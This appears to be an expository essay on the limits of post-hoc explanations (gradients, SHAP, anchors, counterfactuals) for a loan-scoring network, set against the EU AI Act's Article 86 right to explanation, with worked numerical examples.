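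Even a nearly linear network can have a useless gradient. Adding the ripple $0.001\sin(1000u)$, which repeats every 63 euros, to the loan score changes no score by more than 0.001, but it raises the income slope at 40,000 euros from 0.10 to 1.10. An excellent linear surrogate still exists, but the gradient does not give its slope. Günther and colleagues prove that gradients are uninformative for the class of differentiable functions that stay within some $\varepsilon$ of a linear one.

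Gradients become informative if the class of functions has both a limit on steepness and a curvature bound $\beta$. The steepness limit alone is not enough, because a slope can still change arbitrarily fast.

### Conditions for the other methods

The table lists the main results of Günther and colleagues. They assume that the data distribution has a density, and the positive results require this density to be greater than zero everywhere.

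| Explanation | Not informative for | Informative for |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | All differentiable functions; all polynomials | Functions with bounded slope and curvature; polynomials with bounded degree and coefficients |
| SHAP | Decision trees of any depth | Trees of limited depth, if n is large enough |
| Anchor with precision below 1 | Trees of any depth | Trees of limited depth, if n is large enough |
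| Anchor with precision 1 and positive coverage | – | Trees of any depth |
| Some input with a different decision | Trees of any depth; continuous functions | Trees of limited depth, if n is large enough; Lipschitz functions, if the score at that input is also given |
| The nearest input with a different decision | – | Trees of any depth; continuous functions |

The result for SHAP is the least obvious, since SHAP values depend on the network's behaviour far from $x_0$. But $d$ SHAP values give only $d$ equations in $2^d-1$ unknown averages, or 10 equations in 1,023 unknowns for ten features. The values at $x_0$ also depend only on the overall average and on inputs that share at least one feature value with $x_0$. A deep tree can fit any sample with tiny leaves that avoid those inputs, then adjust its output elsewhere to produce the required overall average.

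Additivity alone does not make SHAP informative. In an additive model, SHAP recovers each feature's contribution at $x_0$ exactly, up to a constant. But if the components are one-feature trees of unlimited depth, the contribution of income at one value, for example, does not constrain its contribution at any other value.

An anchor with precision 1 and the nearest counterfactual both avoid the problem because they guarantee the same decision throughout a region. Counterfactual software usually searches for a close input with a different decision but doesn't prove that it is the nearest, so in practice the weaker row of the table applies.

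Measured average fidelity can be useful for many purposes even when an explanation, such as an imperfect anchor, counts as uninformative by Rademacher complexity. Suppose a rule covers 10% of applicants and the network refuses 95% of the applicants covered. Someone who predicts "refused" for a random applicant covered by the rule will be right 95% of the time, which they could not have known without it. The rule still counts as uninformative because a deep tree could give any labels to $n$ sampled applicants, and Rademacher complexity measures only which labelings an explanation rules out, not how unlikely it makes the others.

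### Stating a radius

The repair that matters most for validation leaves the class large and adds to the explanation. Günther and colleagues define a locally stable gradient explanation as the gradient at $x_0$ together with a radius $r$ and a number $\delta$ such that

$$\|\nabla f(x)-\nabla f(y)\| \le \delta\,\|x-y\|$$

for all $x$ and $y$ within $r$ of $x_0$. They prove that this explanation is informative for all differentiable functions whose gradients have at most some fixed length. The proof assumes a compact input space, a positive density, and a ball that lies entirely inside the space. The plain gradient is not informative for the same class.

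The number $\delta$ bounds the curvature in one ball, so the tangent's error there is at most $\delta r^2/2$. With $r=1$ and $\delta=0.06$, the refused applicant can conclude that an income of 50,000 euros would give a score between 0.49 and 0.55, whereas the gradient without the radius would not rule out any score.

A ReLU network cannot meet this condition on a ball that contains a kink. The lender can bound the error of the formula directly instead. Suppose scores lie between 0 and 1 and nothing else is known about the network. The complexity is then 1/2, because the best function scores 1 on inputs labelled $+1$ and 0 on the others. Now the lender proves that the formula is within 0.03 of the score throughout a box with local mass $q$. Each sample point in the box contributes only 0.03 on average, and the complexity falls to

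$$0.5\,(1-q)+0.03\,q.$$

For a box that holds 3% of applicants, that is 0.486. The explanation is informative without any assumption about the network, but it establishes only what happens in the box, and its value by this measure shrinks in proportion to $q$. For an image explanation whose region contains no other real image, the reduction is almost zero. The definition does not capture this difference in size, since it requires only that the complexity fall. Günther and colleagues leave measuring the amount of information to future work.

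Checking the stated radius still requires a proof from the network's weights if the bound must hold everywhere. Published decisions are a poor substitute because the audits studied by Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg require more data as the regions get smaller.

### Attributions that do no better than guessing

An applicant may just want to know whether a higher income would help, and not care about narrowing down a class of functions. Bilodeau and colleagues treat such questions as hypothesis tests. A user sees one feature's attribution and must decide between two behaviours of the network near $x$, such as rising and falling with income. The test's specificity is the probability of recognising the first behaviour, and its sensitivity is the probability of recognising the second, each for the least favourable network. If the user guesses by tossing a coin, specificity and sensitivity add up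 to 1.

Their theorem states that no test based on SHAP or Integrated Gradients (which averages gradients along a path from a baseline input to $x$) can exceed that sum. The theorem applies to every method with two properties: the attributions add up to the gap between the network's output and its average output over the baseline data, and in an additive model each feature's attribution depends only on that feature's component.

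The reason is easy to see with a single feature, where the SHAP value is $f(x)$ minus the average output over the baseline data. Whether $f$ rises or falls near $x$, we can change it far from $x$ to give the average, and hence the SHAP value, any value we like. The theorem requires some baseline data outside the neighbourhood of $x$ and a class of functions rich enough to allow such changes. ReLU networks of moderate size meet the second condition.

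SHAP values can also often have the opposite sign from the slope, even for very simple functions. Take $f(x)=ax^2-x$ at $x=1$, with baseline data that have mean 0 and mean square 0.6. The slope is $2a-1$ and the SHAP value is $0.4a-1$, so their signs differ whenever $a$ is between 0.5 and 2.5. If $a$ has a standard normal distribution, that happens 30% of the time. Bilodeau and colleagues give an error rate between 25% and 50% for functions of this kind, which is correct for baselines with mean 0 but not for every other baseline.

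They also state that the gradient can be used to determine perfectly whether the output is sensitive to sufficiently small changes in a feature. As written, the proposition uses one radius for the whole class of functions. This fails for rich classes, because a function can be flat at $x$ and rise steeply just beyond it, still inside the radius. The claim holds if the curvature is bounded by $\beta$. A radius $\delta\le\varepsilon/(2\beta)$ is then small enough to distinguish output changes above $\delta\varepsilon$ from those below $\delta\varepsilon/2$.

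The theorem concerns the worst-case network, so Bilodeau and colleagues also tested ordinary ones. They trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, moved single features by up to 10% of their range, and compared the attributions with how the output changed. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the five tabular datasets, but no method clearly beat guessing on the three image datasets.

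They propose testing the question directly by querying the network. For ten features and a network with $L=1$, they estimate that about 20,000 random queries detect with 90% probability whether changes of up to 0.05 per feature can move the output by 0.01. This corresponds to a success probability of $0.4^{10}$ per query, which is correct if the affected inputs lie well inside the tested range. If they lie in a corner, the probability can be as low as $0.2^{10}$, which requires about 22 million queries. For an applicant who asks about one particular income, a single query is enough.

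### Faithful to the network or to the task

An explanation's fidelity to the network doesn't establish that people with higher incomes repay more reliably, though a regulator might read "income adds 0.10" that way. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) measured the difference between fidelity and predictive accuracy by fitting a linear surrogate to a network's outputs over a whole dataset and then testing it on the true outcomes.

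The surrogate matched the network's predictions of medical insurance costs with an R² of 0.92. Against the actual costs, the network's R² was 0.87 and the surrogate's was 0.67. A linear formula fitted directly to the costs reached 0.78, so the surrogate predicted costs less accurately than a simple model, despite being faithful to the network.

That gap of 0.11 is suspiciously large. If both linear formulas were exact least-squares fits on the same data, a linear correction to the network's predictions could raise its R² by the same amount, from 0.87 to 0.98. Such an easy improvement is unlikely to remain after training, so the surrogate was probably not the best linear fit on the data used for the comparison.

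A second experiment supports the same point without relying on this gap. Eshbaugh trained networks on California house prices, leaving out the tenth of areas with the highest incomes and the tenth with the lowest. The surrogate matched the network about equally well in the middle-income and highest-income areas, with an R² of about 0.65 in both. But it predicted true prices less accurately than the network in the middle-income areas, where its root-mean-square error was 0.199 higher, and more accurately in the highest-income areas, where its error was 0.086 lower.

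*Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations* (2026) extends the argument to science. Even an accurate model may not work the way the phenomenon it models does, so a faithful explanation of the model can suggest hypotheses about the phenomenon, but outside evidence is needed to support them. This matters less for the refused applicant, who needs an explanation of the network's own decision.

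### What the law asks for

Rao draws the broadest legal conclusion, claiming in a regulatory theorem that no set of rules can both allow AI systems of unlimited complexity and ensure explanations that people can understand and that have negligible error. The proof assumes that the minimum error given by the complexity gap theorem exceeds any negligible error once a model is complex enough. But that minimum doesn't grow with complexity, and for a real-valued score it is zero.

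The packing argument shows only that if the rules permit every network with ten features and $L=1$, they can't also require a description of the whole network that is shorter than 9.8 million bits and always has an error below 0.1. This limit doesn't apply to a rule about one decision. Rao also suggests that regulators should fix, for each purpose, the relevant inputs, the tolerable error and the acceptable kind of explanation. The problems with the proof don't affect that proposal, and a lender could comply with it by stating a region, a formula and a margin.

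Article 86 of the EU's AI Act specifies none of these. The consolidated text on the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* page gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and of "the main elements of the decision taken". They can claim these explanations from the deployer, the organisation that used the system. The right covers decisions based on most of the high-risk systems listed in Annex III, if the decisions have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. It applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide one.

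It is less clear when Article 86 takes effect than what it says. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that the Act's remaining provisions took effect on 2 August 2026 unless this year's amendment postponed them. According to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI*, the postponement for high-risk systems concerns Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so on this reading it already applies. But Section 1 contains the rules that classify systems as high-risk, and Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for Annex III systems. Article 86 may therefore have little practical effect until then.

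Günther and colleagues find it hard to imagine that current local explanation methods could be appropriate under the Act, unless the developer also vouches that the function is simple or that the explanation is locally stable. Bordt, Finck and colleagues had already argued in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) that such methods fail when the provider and the recipient have opposing interests, but Günther and colleagues' objection applies even to an honest provider.

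This is a strong argument against sending someone only a list of SHAP values, but a weaker one against limited explanations in general, because the law has purposes other than reconstructing the network. *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from the European Consumer Organisation (BEUC), argues that an explanation must enable people to recognise a violation of their rights, complain and challenge the decision. The disclosures it calls for include the system's purpose and the specific data used. Before the Act's adoption, a legal scholar writing for AlgoSoc also argued that the right, despite its limits, could be useful for protecting individuals.

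Suppose the lender had recorded an income of 14,000 euros instead of 40,000. A letter listing the recorded data would let the applicant spot the error and contest the refusal. In the framework of Günther and colleagues, that list is a trivial explanation because it doesn't depend on the network. The applicant couldn't detect discrimination from a letter about one decision, though, because that would require knowing how the network treats other people.

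Advice about what to change also goes beyond the decision itself. If the loan curve continued past 50,000 euros, the lender could truthfully write that an income of 55,000 would have led to approval, since the score there would be 0.5025. But an applicant who reapplied with an income of 65,000 would score 0.4825 and be refused again. The lender could instead write that the network approves everyone with an income between 54,000 and 59,000 euros and a debt ratio of at most 45%. That rule is no harder to read, and it is informative whatever the rest of the network looks like, provided that the lender has proved it and some applicants fall within it.
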